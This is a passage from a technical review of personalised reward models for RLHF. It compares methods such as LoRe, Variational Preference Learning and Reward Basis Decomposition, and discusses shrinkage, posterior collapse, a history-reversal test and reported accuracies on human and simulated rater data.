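where all raters share B, and W_i belongs to rater i. The inner dimension k, called the rank, limits how many directions of change B can offer, and the theory also caps the size of each rater's total change. W_i is much larger than a list of K weights. If Θ has 4,096 rows and columns and k = 8, each rater has 32,768 individual numbers. Two of the three training procedures begin by fitting one adapter to all the raters' choices, which makes the starting point for each individual a kind of fitted average.

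| Method | Common to all raters | Individual | Limits on the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | K directions | K weights, non-negative, adding up to one | Must be an average of the directions |
| PAL | Network and K prototypes | K weights, non-negative, adding up to one | Must be an average of the prototypes |
| Reward-feature model | Network with K features | K weights of either sign | Number of features, regularisation |
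| Shared adapter | Initial model and matrix B | Matrix W_i | Rank k, cap on total change |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | K directions and population weights | K deviations of either sign | Number of directions, ridge penalty |

### The objective of Reward Basis Decomposition

Of these five methods, only Reward Basis Decomposition has a separate term for what raters share and a penalty on departing from it. Eldagla and colleagues write each rater's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, and fit V, w̄ and every δ_u together by minimising

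L = −(1/n) Σ_u Σ_{Δ in D_u} log σ(Δᵀ V(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + (λ_δ/N) Σ_u ‖V δ_u‖²

N is the number of raters, D_u contains rater u's choices, and n is the total number of choices. The first term is the average Bradley–Terry loss. The second is a ridge penalty on the population direction, V w̄, and the third is a ridge penalty on the individual deviations. To add a new rater, the developer freezes V and w̄ and fits only δ_u, so a rater with no choices gets the population direction.

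Both penalties apply to directions, not to the raw weights. Doubling V and halving all the weights leaves every score unchanged but would cut a penalty on the raw weights to a quarter. Training could therefore shrink such a penalty toward zero without bringing anyone's scores closer to the population's.

To see how strongly the penalty acts on one rater, multiply the objective by n:

nL = −Σ_u Σ_{Δ in D_u} log σ(Δᵀ V(w̄ + δ_u)) + nλ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ (n/N) Σ_u ‖V δ_u‖²

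A rater with n_u choices now has n_u loss terms, set against a penalty of λ_δ(n/N)‖V δ_u‖². The factor n/N is the average number of choices per rater, and it is the same for everybody. Dividing by n_u gives the strength of the penalty relative to each of the rater's own choices:

λ_δ n/(N n_u) = λ_δ/(N s_u)

where s_u = n_u/n is the rater's share of the data. The smaller the share, the stronger the pull.

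For example, suppose raters average 200 choices. The penalty per choice is 4λ_δ for a rater with 50 choices and 0.5λ_δ for a rater with 400. If everyone else then doubled their number of choices, the penalty per choice for the rater with 50 would rise to almost 8λ_δ. By contrast, the classical shrinkage weight T/(T + V), where V is the error variance, depends only on the rater's own data once T is known.

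The classical weight also approaches 1 as data accumulates. Here, if every rater makes twice as many choices, their shares stay the same and so does the pull, unless the developer lowers λ_δ. Eldagla and colleagues used validation to choose both penalties from a grid of values between 0.001 and 10. They selected 0.01 for the population direction and 10, the largest value available, for the deviations. Validation accuracy differed by only about 0.001 between settings, so this choice is weak evidence for strong shrinkage.

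### What the fitted directions mean

It would be convenient to read the columns of V as a list of the things people care about, but the data doesn't determine those columns. Take the brevity and warmth directions, v₁ and v₂, and a rater with weights 3 and 1. Replace the columns with v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, and give the rater weights 2 and 1. The personal direction is

2(v₁ + v₂) + 1(v₁ − v₂) = 3v₁ + v₂

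which is exactly what it was before. Neither new column stands for brevity or warmth alone, yet every prediction is the same.

For any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and each weight vector w with R⁻¹w leaves Vw unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. The penalties don't change either, since they depend only on V w̄ and V δ_u. Eldagla and colleagues note that a suitable R can give a column any desired cosine with a concept such as helpfulness. LoRe's constraint rules out many choices of R because they would make some weights negative.

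The same argument applies to reward-feature models with no penalty on the weights, which can also be positive or negative. Barreto and colleagues suggest that each feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use to express their preferences. But mixing the features and adjusting the weights to match would change the criteria without changing the predictions.

The population direction, V w̄, and each rater's personal direction stay the same under every such change of columns, so Eldagla and colleagues interpret only these. When they need separate axes, they find the directions along which the raters' deviations vary most, then rotate these axes to make them easier to interpret.

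The population direction does depend on the penalties, however. Adding any list of numbers to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves all the scores unchanged, so the raters' choices alone can't determine how much of a preference is shared. Setting the derivatives of L to zero shows how the penalties settle it:

average of V δ_u over raters = (λ_pop/λ_δ) V w̄

With the chosen values, the right-hand side is a thousandth of the population direction, so the population direction is almost exactly the plain average of the raters' personal directions. Raters with few choices still have little effect on this average, because the penalty keeps their personal directions close to the population direction.

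### Preferences outside the span

All these methods share a limit that more data from the rater can't remove. Suppose a rater cares whether an answer cites its sources, and two answers differ only in that respect. If none of the shared directions responds to the difference, both answers get the same K scores, and therefore the same total whatever the rater's weights. The model then gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, however many examples it has from the rater. More examples only improve its estimate of the preferences that a weighted sum of the shared directions can represent.

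LoRe and PAL are stricter still, because averages cannot reach every preference within the span. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to new raters who fall outside the region enclosed by its prototypes, and suggest learning new prototypes as such people arrive. Barreto and colleagues mention adding hand-written features, for instance for factuality, but these would help only with preferences that somebody had thought to include.

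Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the reward that rater i loses in their adapter method. The effect of the limit appears in the bound as a term b_i, the squared distance between the change that would capture the rater's true preferences and the rater's part of the best rank-k approximation for all raters together. Unlike other terms in the bound, b_i does not shrink as raters make more choices.

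That best approximation minimises the total squared error, which puts rare preferences at a disadvantage. Suppose 95 raters each need a change of one unit in one direction, and 5 raters each need a change of three units in another direction at right angles to it. If k = 1, leaving out the smaller group's direction adds 5 × 9 = 45 to the error, while leaving out the larger group's adds 95. The approximation therefore keeps the larger group's direction, and b_i is 9 for each of the five. A second direction would fit both groups, but developers who choose the number of directions by average accuracy may see little benefit from adding it.

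### When raters differ enough

The system must also learn the shared directions, which requires raters whose preferences differ. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) works out how much they must differ. Kang measures success by regret, the reward a rater loses when the system's top answer isn't the rater's real favourite, summed over all rounds of use. If the raters are diverse enough, the total regret of a simple learner that keeps refitting its model to all the choices so far never exceeds a fixed limit. If they are not, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

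To be diverse enough, the raters must have weights that together cover every shared direction that could change somebody's best answer. This holds if the average of λλᵀ over raters is an invertible matrix, where λ is a rater's list of true weights. Any error in the shared directions then affects some raters' scores, so their choices can reveal it. An invertible average requires at least as many raters as directions, so the five raters in Liu and colleagues' experiment could make it invertible for at most five directions.

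The condition is either met or not, so a direction that matters to only one rater in a thousand still counts as covered. But Kang's ceiling grows with the inverse square of the gap in average loss between the true model and a harmful alternative. An error that affects few raters barely changes the average loss, so the ceiling can be extremely high when some preferences are rare.

Barreto and colleagues derive a related bound on the error in predicting the wider population. The bound approaches zero as more raters are added, but some error remains if a fixed group of raters only makes more choices. For a fixed number of choices, the bound is lowest when each choice comes from a different rater. Such a dataset would suit learning the shared features but leave almost nothing from which to fit any one person's weights.

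Kang assumes that every rater's true reward lies exactly within the span of the shared directions. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which developers can learn those directions, but it doesn't show that human preferences fit within them. Kang's supporting simulation is built to satisfy the assumption. It has 10 artificial raters and 10 latent directions, and runs for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per rater, compared with a median of 19 in PRISM. Liu and colleagues drop Kang's assumption, and their bound is tightest when raters vary substantially along all k shared directions and very little outside them.

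## Priors, shared starting points and models that ignore the rater

Reward Basis Decomposition explicitly penalises departures from the population direction. Other methods link raters' models less explicitly, through a prior on a hidden variable, a common starting point or a shared network that takes each rater's past choices as input. With some of these methods, the scores can stop depending on a rater's history even though the system still takes it as input.

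### A hidden variable for each rater

Variational Preference Learning, a method by Poddar and colleagues, uses an encoder to estimate a rater's hidden variable, z, from a few past choices, and a decoder to score answers given z. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance s² for each number in z, and the decoder uses a z drawn from that distribution. The model needs no further training for a new rater, because one pass through the encoder estimates their z.

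Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over raters:

E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − β · KL(q(z | D) ‖ N(0, I))

Here D is the rater's history, q is the encoder's distribution for z, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-probability of the rater's choices, so it rewards a z that helps to predict them. The second term subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q lies from the prior, which is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Each dimension contributes

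½(μ² + s² − log s² − 1)

The μ² term is a ridge penalty on the rater's estimated taste. The rest is smallest when s² = 1, so it penalises the encoder for estimating that taste with a smaller variance than the prior's.

Because the first term is an average over choices, a Bayesian would set β to 1/n for a rater with n choices. In practice, developers fix β in advance.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on artificial raters built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored for several qualities. One type of rater always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and they removed the pairs on which both types agreed. With GPT-2, the method predicted 75% of choices correctly, against 50% for a pooled reward model. With four types of rater, the figures were 61% and 53%. When they flipped half the labels in each history at random, accuracy fell to that of the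 pooled model, as it should when the history contains no information about the rater.

### Posterior collapse

The same thing can happen when the history is informative. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that Variational Preference Learning suffers from posterior collapse, a failure known from other models with hidden variables. The encoder gives every rater the same distribution over z, and the decoder's scores stop depending on z. The system still collects past choices and computes a z from them, so it looks personalised, but it has become a pooled reward model with an unused input. Unlike ordinary shrinkage, which gives a small weight to raters with little data, collapse gives every rater a weight of zero, however much data they supply.

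Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the decoder ignores z. Choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the decoder does better without it. The decoder also receives the full prompt and answer, which are enough to fit the preferences that raters share. Once the decoder ignores z, the first term of the objective no longer trains the encoder to make z informative, and only the penalty still affects the encoder. In Kim and Kim's measurements, the encoder's outputs carried some signal at first and then drifted to the prior.

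An overly strong penalty can't fully explain the collapse. For a rater with ten choices, the Bayesian value of β would be 0.1, but the largest of the three values Kim and Kim tried was 0.00003. With two types of rater, the hidden variable collapsed at the smallest value and stayed at least partly active at the two larger ones. With four types, it collapsed at all three.

Activity here means the share of dimensions in z whose mean varies noticeably from rater to rater. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.000003.

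| Method | Accuracy, two types | Active dimensions | Accuracy, four types | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| Variational Preference Learning | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided Preference Learning | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With two types of rater, 91% of the dimensions were active, but the method predicted choices no better than the pooled model. An encoder can therefore tell raters apart without improving predictions, and a developer who checked only that z varied would miss the problem.

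Collapse also occurs outside text. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) observed it in simulated control tasks when the state space was large and the tasks were longer (*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*).

### The reversed rater

Kim and Kim test for collapse by taking a rater's history, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair, and giving the result to the encoder. The swapped history describes an imaginary rater who made exactly the opposite choices. If the encoder's output stays the same, the encoder has not captured what the rater chose.

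The test used a toy dataset called Pets, in which two types of rater both like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about cats and dogs. With Llama-3.2-3B, reversing the history reversed the sign of μ and left the variance almost unchanged. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, neither changed, so the variable had collapsed. Yet the 8B version correctly predicted 75% of choices in the main accuracy comparison, against 61% for the pooled model. A fully collapsed model should not reach 75%, so the run in the reversal test may not have been typical.

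Swap-guided Preference Learning builds the mirror pattern into training with three changes:

1. An extra loss pushes μ for the reversed history to point the opposite way from μ for the real one, and keeps the variances alike.
2. A series of transformations reshapes the Gaussian for z into a more flexible distribution. The part of the encoder's output that changes sign under reversal controls how z shifts, and the part that stays the same controls how z stretches.
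3. The decoder uses z to rescale and shift the answer's embedding, so that z can affect the score more for some raters than for others.

The gain over the pooled model was about 5 percentage points with four types of rater but only 1 with two. The transformations matter most. On their own they raised accuracy with four types from 57.2% to 59.1%, and adding either the extra loss or the new decoder brought it to about 62%. With both of those but no transformations, the variable still collapsed. When Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels, the 3B model's accuracy was 61.4% with the new decoder and 58.1% without it, although most dimensions of z were active either way.

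Short histories remain a problem. When each rater supplied only two to four pairs, the method's lead over the pooled model fell to 1.2 points.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, blame the collapse on estimating each rater in isolation. They change the prior to a mixture of several Gaussians learned from all raters, each paired with a shared scoring function. The closer a rater's distribution is to one of the Gaussians, the more weight its scoring function gets for that rater. The penalty then pulls a rater toward any of several centres, which suits a population made up of distinct groups. Every Gaussian has equal weight in the prior, even if few raters are near it, but a rare taste gets its own Gaussian only if the model learns one for it during training.

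### A common starting point

Meta Reward Modeling has no prior and no penalty on the individual deviation. The pull toward its baseline comes from stopping early. Cai and colleagues give each rater a few weights on shared scoring functions, two in their main experiments, and train with two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, every rater's weights start at w₀. The system takes one gradient step, or a few, to fit a small part of the rater's choices, 10% in the experiments.
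2. In the outer loop, the system tests the adapted weights on the other 90%. It then changes w₀ and the scoring functions so that the same inner steps would have given better predictions.

A new rater gets only the inner loop. To see why this acts as shrinkage, take a single weight and suppose the loss on the rater's choices is ½h(w − x)², where x is the value that fits those choices best and h measures how sharply the loss rises away from it. A gradient step of size η moves the weight from w₀ to

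(1 − ηh)w₀ + ηh·x

This is a weighted average of the starting point and the rater's own estimate, with a shrinkage weight of ηh on the rater's estimate. After n steps the weight is 1 − (1 − ηh)ⁿ. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance, the weight is 0.1 after one step and 0.65 after ten. Cai and colleagues add up the loss over a rater's choices, so doubling the number of choices roughly doubles h and raises the weight after one step from 0.1 to about 0.2. The classical formula T/(T + V) would raise it only to 0.18.

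In this simplified case, the best w₀ is the plain average of the raters' own estimates if all raters adapt equally fast and count equally. Raters who adapt quickly have less influence on w₀ because their models soon move away from it.

Cai and colleagues' choice of optimiser could make the pull toward the shared starting point independent of how much data a rater provides. Their paper's equations show an ordinary gradient step, but they report using Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, in both loops. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the size of the gradient. If the inner loop starts Adam afresh for each rater, a single step on PRISM would move each weight by about 0.001, whether the rater had made three choices or three hundred. With two weights, each moving up or down by that amount, the raters could end up at only four points.

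The learned start does help. On PRISM, training each rater's weights without it lowered held-out accuracy by just under two points.

### A generic rater

In P-RLHF, short for Personalized-RLHF, the common element is an imaginary rater. Li, Lipton and Liu (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give rater u the embedding

e_u = e₀ + o_u

where e₀ belongs to a generic rater and o_u is the individual's offset. The system places e_u in front of the text, as if it were an extra word, and a shared language model scores the result. Somebody new gets e₀ alone. The training loss counts every choice twice:

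α × (loss using e_u) + (1 − α) × (loss using e₀)

Unlike the deviation in Reward Basis Decomposition, the offset carries no penalty on its size. The second term trains the generic rater to predict everybody's choices. With α = 1, training never uses e₀ by itself, so the data can't determine what the generic rater prefers. With a smaller α, the shared network also has to give sensible scores from e₀ alone. Individuals stay tied to the common model because they use the same network and start from the same e₀. Li and colleagues also trained for a single pass through the data, which probably kept the offsets small.

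They tested this on the ten most active raters in Reddit TL;DR.

| Reward model | Ten known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.27% | 59.20% |
| Individual offsets, α = 1 | 58.59% | 57.10% |
| Individual offsets, α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 60.65% |

Without the generic term, personalisation did worse than pooling. With it, accuracy rose by 1.45 points both for known raters and for new raters, who have no offset. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from a better generic rater, although Li and colleagues take the gain for known raters as evidence that the model accommodates personal preferences.

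### Reading the history

A developer can also put a rater's past choices directly in a language model's prompt, label the chosen and rejected answers, and train the model to score a new answer accordingly. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the reversal test to reward models of this kind. They used two small language models and three sets of simulated raters, two from UltraFeedback and one from PersonalLLM, with four past choices per rater.

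They swapped the labels in some or all of the past pairs without changing the texts. They kept an altered history only if it fitted at least one simulated rater and every rater it fitted would prefer the other answer to the new prompt. The model changed its previously correct predictions only 14.05% of the time on average, even though these raters wanted the opposite answer.

The models made some use of the history. On the data with two types of rater, including it raised training accuracy from about 49% to between 97% and 99.8%, but accuracy on new prompts was only 52% to 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the rater had seen. A model may have used the particular set of past pairs to identify a training example and reproduce its answer. Telling one model to attend to the labels did not reliably help. Its flip rate rose from 6.8% to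 9.0% with two types of rater and fell from 20.8% to 8.2% with four.

Their remedy, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training, writes each past choice into the model's weights. Selected layers start from a shared matrix W₀, and each choice adds

η · v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the layer's activations at the end of the chosen and rejected answers, and v is a direction associated with higher scores, derived from the final scoring layer. The update raises a new answer's score to the extent that its activations resemble those of the chosen answers more than those of the rejected ones. The update has a simple formula, so the model needs no separate training run for each rater. It also no longer needs the history in its prompt.

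Swapping the labels negates k⁺ − k⁻. Suppose the shared weights give answer A a lead of M₀ over answer B, and the rater's history adds Δ. The lead is then M₀ + Δ with the real history and M₀ − Δ with the fully reversed one, which Wang and colleagues prove for a single-layer block. Reversing the history therefore changes the predicted preference only when the rater's contribution, Δ, is larger in magnitude than the shared baseline, M₀.

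In their experiments the flip rate rose to 77.81%. Held-out accuracy rose too, as the results for Llama-3.2-1B show.

| Method | UltraFeedback, two types | UltraFeedback, four types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 50.2% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Swap-guided Preference Learning | 50.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% |
| History in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
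| Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

Meta Reward Modeling came second on all three, at 71%, 62% and 57%. Swap-guided Preference Learning barely beat the pooled model, which fits Kim and Kim's own finding that its advantage shrinks when histories are short. All the raters were simulated, and their labels always matched their tastes. Human raters make mistakes, and a method that responds strongly to four labels would also respond strongly to any that were wrong.

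### Reversal as a general check

Anyone can run the reversal test on a personalised reward model without knowing how the model works inside. For the simple shrinkage formula, the test also separates the rater's contribution from the baseline's. If a history gives the estimate w·x + (1 − w)·m, the reversed history gives −w·x + (1 − w)·m. Their average is the baseline's contribution, (1 − w)·m, and half their difference is the rater's, w·x. If the two histories produce identical scores for every answer, the scores come entirely from the baseline.

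Identical predictions are weaker evidence than identical scores that a model ignores the rater. In the earlier example, the average taste for brevity is 1 and a rater with few choices gets a weight of 0.2, so reversing the rater's history changes the sign of the model's estimate only if the rater's own estimate is more than 4 units from zero. For most raters the prediction would stay the same, even though the model is using their choices as the formula prescribes. Repeating the test with longer histories distinguishes shrinkage from collapse, because the effect of reversal should grow with the amount of data under shrinkage and stay at zero under collapse.

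Justified caution about drawing conclusions from four choices is unlikely to explain why only 14% of predictions changed in Wang and colleagues' test, although that figure alone can't rule it out. Test-time training used equally short histories and predicted far more of the choices correctly on the two-type data, so those histories contained information that the prompt-reading models failed to use.

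The test is harder to interpret with human raters. Reversing every choice also reverses preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as preferring a coherent answer to a garbled one. The reversed choices may describe nobody, so a good model might reasonably respond little to them. Wang and colleagues could discard implausible reversals because they knew the rule behind each simulated rater's choices, but nobody knows such a rule for a real person. A large response to reversal doesn't show that the model has learned the rater's preferences either, since a model that overfits a few noisy choices would also respond strongly.

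## Whether the individual part predicts real raters' choices

A model can respond to a rater's history without predicting that rater's other choices any better. The most direct test on human data found no gain from the individual part. Other studies of real raters found gains of four points or less, except for one paper with a preprocessing fault that affected its results. Gains of more than ten points are common in studies of simulated raters.

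### Setting the deviations to zero

In Reward Basis Decomposition, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the whole model, measured its held-out accuracy, then set every deviation to zero and measured it again.

The experiment used 200 raters from the English part of Community Alignment. Each had at least 50 pairs, and the median was 225. Of the conversation turns, 20% were reserved for choosing settings and another 20% for the test. All pairs from a turn were kept together so that the model never trained on an answer that was in the test. The fit was repeated with between 1 and 20 shared directions and five random seeds.

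The pretrained reward head predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 3.0 points more. Setting every rater's deviation from the shared direction to zero lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs. The whole improvement over the pretrained head therefore came from fitting one shared direction to these raters.

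An average gain of a full point would have been obvious, but a benefit confined to a few people might not have been. If 2% of raters had gained ten points each, the average would have risen by only 0.2 points, about one standard deviation.

The personal directions also suggest that the model learned little about individuals. Eldagla and colleagues refitted the model on different splits of a larger group of 941 raters. The average cosine between directions from different splits was 0.86 for both the population direction and the personal directions, as it would be if each personal direction were nearly a copy of the population direction.

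The results on PRISM were similar. The population direction predicted 63.3% of held-out choices, compared with 59.0% for the pretrained head, but a rater's own direction predicted that rater's choices about as well as a direction fitted to another rater.

### Less penalty, more data, new raters

The tuned penalty on deviations was the largest of the candidate values, so it might have suppressed real individual differences. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tried nine values from 0 to 16. The contribution of the deviations stayed within noise at every value. With no penalty, it was −0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

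Even without the penalty, the deviations were not completely free, because training ended when results on the validation data levelled off, and stopping early restrains the deviations much as a penalty does. Assuming the penalty on the population direction stayed in place, the model could have reduced its loss by moving everything the raters shared into their deviations, until the population direction was zero. Setting the deviations to zero would then have ruined the predictions. Doing so made almost no difference, so training must have stopped well before that point. But this stopping rule would have let the deviations keep growing for as long as they improved predictions on the validation data, so the result still counts against a large individual effect.

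There was also no gain among the raters with the most data, either the 141 with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. But the pair counts overstate how much each person contributed. One choice among four answers yields up to three pairs, so 250 pairs represent roughly 83 choices, about 50 of which went into training.

To test the model on new raters, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared part to 140 people, froze it, and learned only a deviation for each of the other 60.

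| Pairs from each new rater | Pretrained reward head | Population direction | With individual deviation | Change from adding the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 points |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 points |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 points |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 points |

Adding the individual deviation never improved predictions of raters' choices. The losses are uncertain because they come from three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points at 5 pairs. The population direction, however, beat the pretrained head by 2.9 points on raters whose choices were not used to fit it.

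A well-chosen shrinkage weight should not make predictions worse on average, because it can fall to zero when a rater's choices are uninformative. The losses at 5 and 10 pairs suggest that the model gave those few pairs too much weight. With w = T/(T + V), that would happen if the variance between raters, T, was smaller than the penalty implied, at least for the differences this model can represent.

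### Planted tastes

A method that cannot detect individual tastes would also find no gain, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two positive controls, tests into which they had built individual tastes.

The first used the 60 simulated raters described earlier. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote answers that differed in one named quality at a time, and the average difference between their embeddings gave a direction for each quality. Each simulated rater liked a few of these qualities and disliked a few others. All the raters judged the same pool of 1,200 answers, because if each had judged answers written for them, one direction for the whole population could have scored well just by detecting which answers were tailored to somebody.

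On prompts kept out of training, a rater's own direction predicted their choices about 40 points better than another rater's direction did, averaged over four seeds. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

The simulated raters had 240 pairs each, far more than most people in PRISM. The second control used PRISM's own answers and 15 pairs per rater:

1. Choose a direction in the embedding space and remove whatever difference each real pair has along it.
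2. Divide the raters into two groups with opposite tastes.
3. Add an artificial difference along that direction, so that one group's chosen answers always lie further along it and the other group's always lie less far.
4. Fit the model and test it on held-out pairs.

Accuracy was 54% with a random direction and no artificial preference added. Adding the preference raised accuracy to 83%, and the model placed 99% of raters in the correct group. A direction fitted to each rater predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for one fitted to all raters. Results were nearly the same for the confidence and fluency directions.

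These controls rule out some simple explanations for the null result. The method can represent opposite tastes, and 15 pairs per rater are enough to detect a strong taste that many people share.

But the planted preference was very strong. Even the weakest one tested was half as long as the typical difference between two answers' whole embeddings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, such a difference usually has only about 1/64 of its length along a randomly chosen direction, so the planted preference was about 32 times larger than an ordinary difference along that direction. This comparison is rough because real embeddings are not spread evenly in all directions, but no strength between zero and this one was tested. Having only two groups also made the task easier, because the model could learn the direction from everybody's pairs and then only had to infer each rater's side. For a taste that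 only one person in the dataset has, the model would have to learn the direction from that person's pairs alone.

Both controls also represent taste as a fixed direction in the embedding space, but many plausible preferences don't have that form. For example, a rater might want detail about medicine and brevity about everything else. The frozen embedding may also have lost some of what a rater cares about. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist. Even in their simulations, the method matched only about half of the raters to the direction planted for them rather than to another rater's.

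### What happened to LoRe's 71%

The published results for LoRe appeared to show a large individual effect on human data. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a pooled reward model. It did equally well on raters from the training data and on new raters, even though each rater in both groups supplied fewer than four examples.

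When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released with that paper, they found that it stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. As a result, only the rejected answers reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and a model could pick the right answer in every pair by detecting the brackets. The held-out pairs had the same flaw, so the test could not expose it. The shared directions all converged on the one that detected the formatting.

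The released code reached about 98% accuracy with this fault. Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way and discarded the 151 of 12,999 turns that had no rejected answer. Accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model.

LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues privately that the preprocessing fault had affected LoRe's reported accuracies, so the published 71.0% is unreliable. However, the faulty code did not reproduce that figure, so we cannot tell from the fall from 98% to 59% how much of the 71.0% was spurious, or treat 59% as its corrected value.

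The second fault was the incorrect anchor described earlier, where the code used part of an internal layer instead of the pretrained reward head. This made the baseline wrong too. This fault can't explain LoRe's poor results in the later comparison on Community Alignment, because Eldagla and colleagues corrected it and also switched off the anchor penalty, which was the setting most favourable to LoRe.

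In that comparison, LoRe with five or more directions scored 3.2 points below the pretrained head. It fitted 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only 61% of held-out ones, while Reward Basis Decomposition fitted 72.5% and predicted 67%. With a single direction, which makes it an ordinary pooled model, LoRe came within 0.4 points of the pretrained head. Extra directions made it easier for LoRe to memorise training choices, and it had no ridge penalty to prevent this.

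### Small gains on PRISM and Reddit

Cai and colleagues also ran LoRe, along with their own Meta Reward Modeling, on PRISM and Reddit TL;DR. Like Bose and colleagues, they trained on half the raters, treated the other half as new and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits. The table gives average accuracy over both halves. The Reddit columns show results with 100 training pairs per rater.

| Method | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | Reddit, Bose and colleagues | Reddit, Cai and colleagues |
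|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 58.0% | 59.5% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
| Pooled reward model | 62.5% | 64.4% | 60.0% | 67.8% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 61.4% | 64.3% | 62.9% | 67.6% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | 64.9% | – | 68.8% |

The two sets of results differ even for the pretrained model, which neither group trained, so only comparisons within a column are safe. In the PRISM results of Cai and colleagues, LoRe scored 1.4 points below the pooled model, and Meta Reward Modeling scored half a point above it. Their headline figure for Meta Reward Modeling is higher, at 65.3%, but it uses embeddings from a newer pretrained model than the one used for LoRe and the pooled model. Only the version with the newer embeddings had a statistically significant lead over the best competing method.

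The gains were slightly larger on Reddit. Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by 1.0 point with 100 training pairs per rater and by 1.2 with 150, while LoRe beat it by 0.5 both times. Cai and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the richer data from each rater, as shrinkage would predict. But the Reddit experiment also involves 40 raters instead of 1,287, and summaries instead of conversations, so the amount of data may not be the only reason.

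It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from the individual part. Meta Reward Modeling trains its shared scoring functions differently from the pooled model and gives extra influence to raters whose choices it predicts badly. Either difference could improve predictions without personal weights. But accuracy for new raters rose as they supplied more examples, which suggests the personal weights contributed something. PEBS improved predictions on PRISM by more than this, but it did so by better predicting the scale of people's ratings, which didn't change the predicted choices.

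### Large gains on simulated raters

Dong and colleagues tested eight methods on two simulated datasets and one with human raters. In P-SOUPS, one of the simulated datasets, six artificial raters have opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. The human data came from the five most active Reddit raters. The table shows results for five of the reward models with the most training data.

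| Reward model | PersonalLLM (simulated) | P-SOUPS (simulated) | Reddit TL;DR (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 62% | 51% | 65% |
| Pooled | 74% | 49% | 64% |
| Separate model for each rater | 86% | 80% | 62% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| P-RLHF | 88% | 86% | 68% |

P-RLHF, the method with a generic rater and individual offsets, beat the pooled model by 14 points on PersonalLLM, 37 on P-SOUPS and 4 on Reddit. On Reddit, separate models did worse than the pooled model.

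That 4-point lead is the best evidence here that personalisation helps predict human choices, but it covers five people and has no error bars. Even without training on these raters, the pretrained model beat the pooled one, so the pooled model was not a strong comparison. In the earlier Reddit experiment by P-RLHF's own developers, new raters with no individual offset gained as much as known raters. Some of the 4 points could likewise come from a better shared part.

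Bose and colleagues also found that LoRe beat the pooled model on PersonalLLM, by 7.4 points when the simulated raters were most diverse and by 2.8 when they were nearly uniform. Each pair contained the simulated rater's highest- and lowest-scored answers from a set of eight, so few choices were close. These results come from the same paper as the unreliable PRISM figure, but a gain that grows with diversity is plausible for raters built as mixtures of shared scoring functions.

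Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, which is somewhat closer to testing on human preferences because developers train those models on human choices. The models agree on most answers, so the researchers kept only the examples on which at least three of the eight or ten models disagreed with the majority. On these examples, their reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. They conjecture that its advantage would be greater with real people, because each reward model averages over many people's tastes. The null result from Reward Basis Decomposition doesn't support this conjecture, but it doesn't refute it either, because the reward-feature model can learn new features from individual raters' choices, whereas Reward Basis Decomposition has to use a frozen embedding.

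### Preferences written out in words

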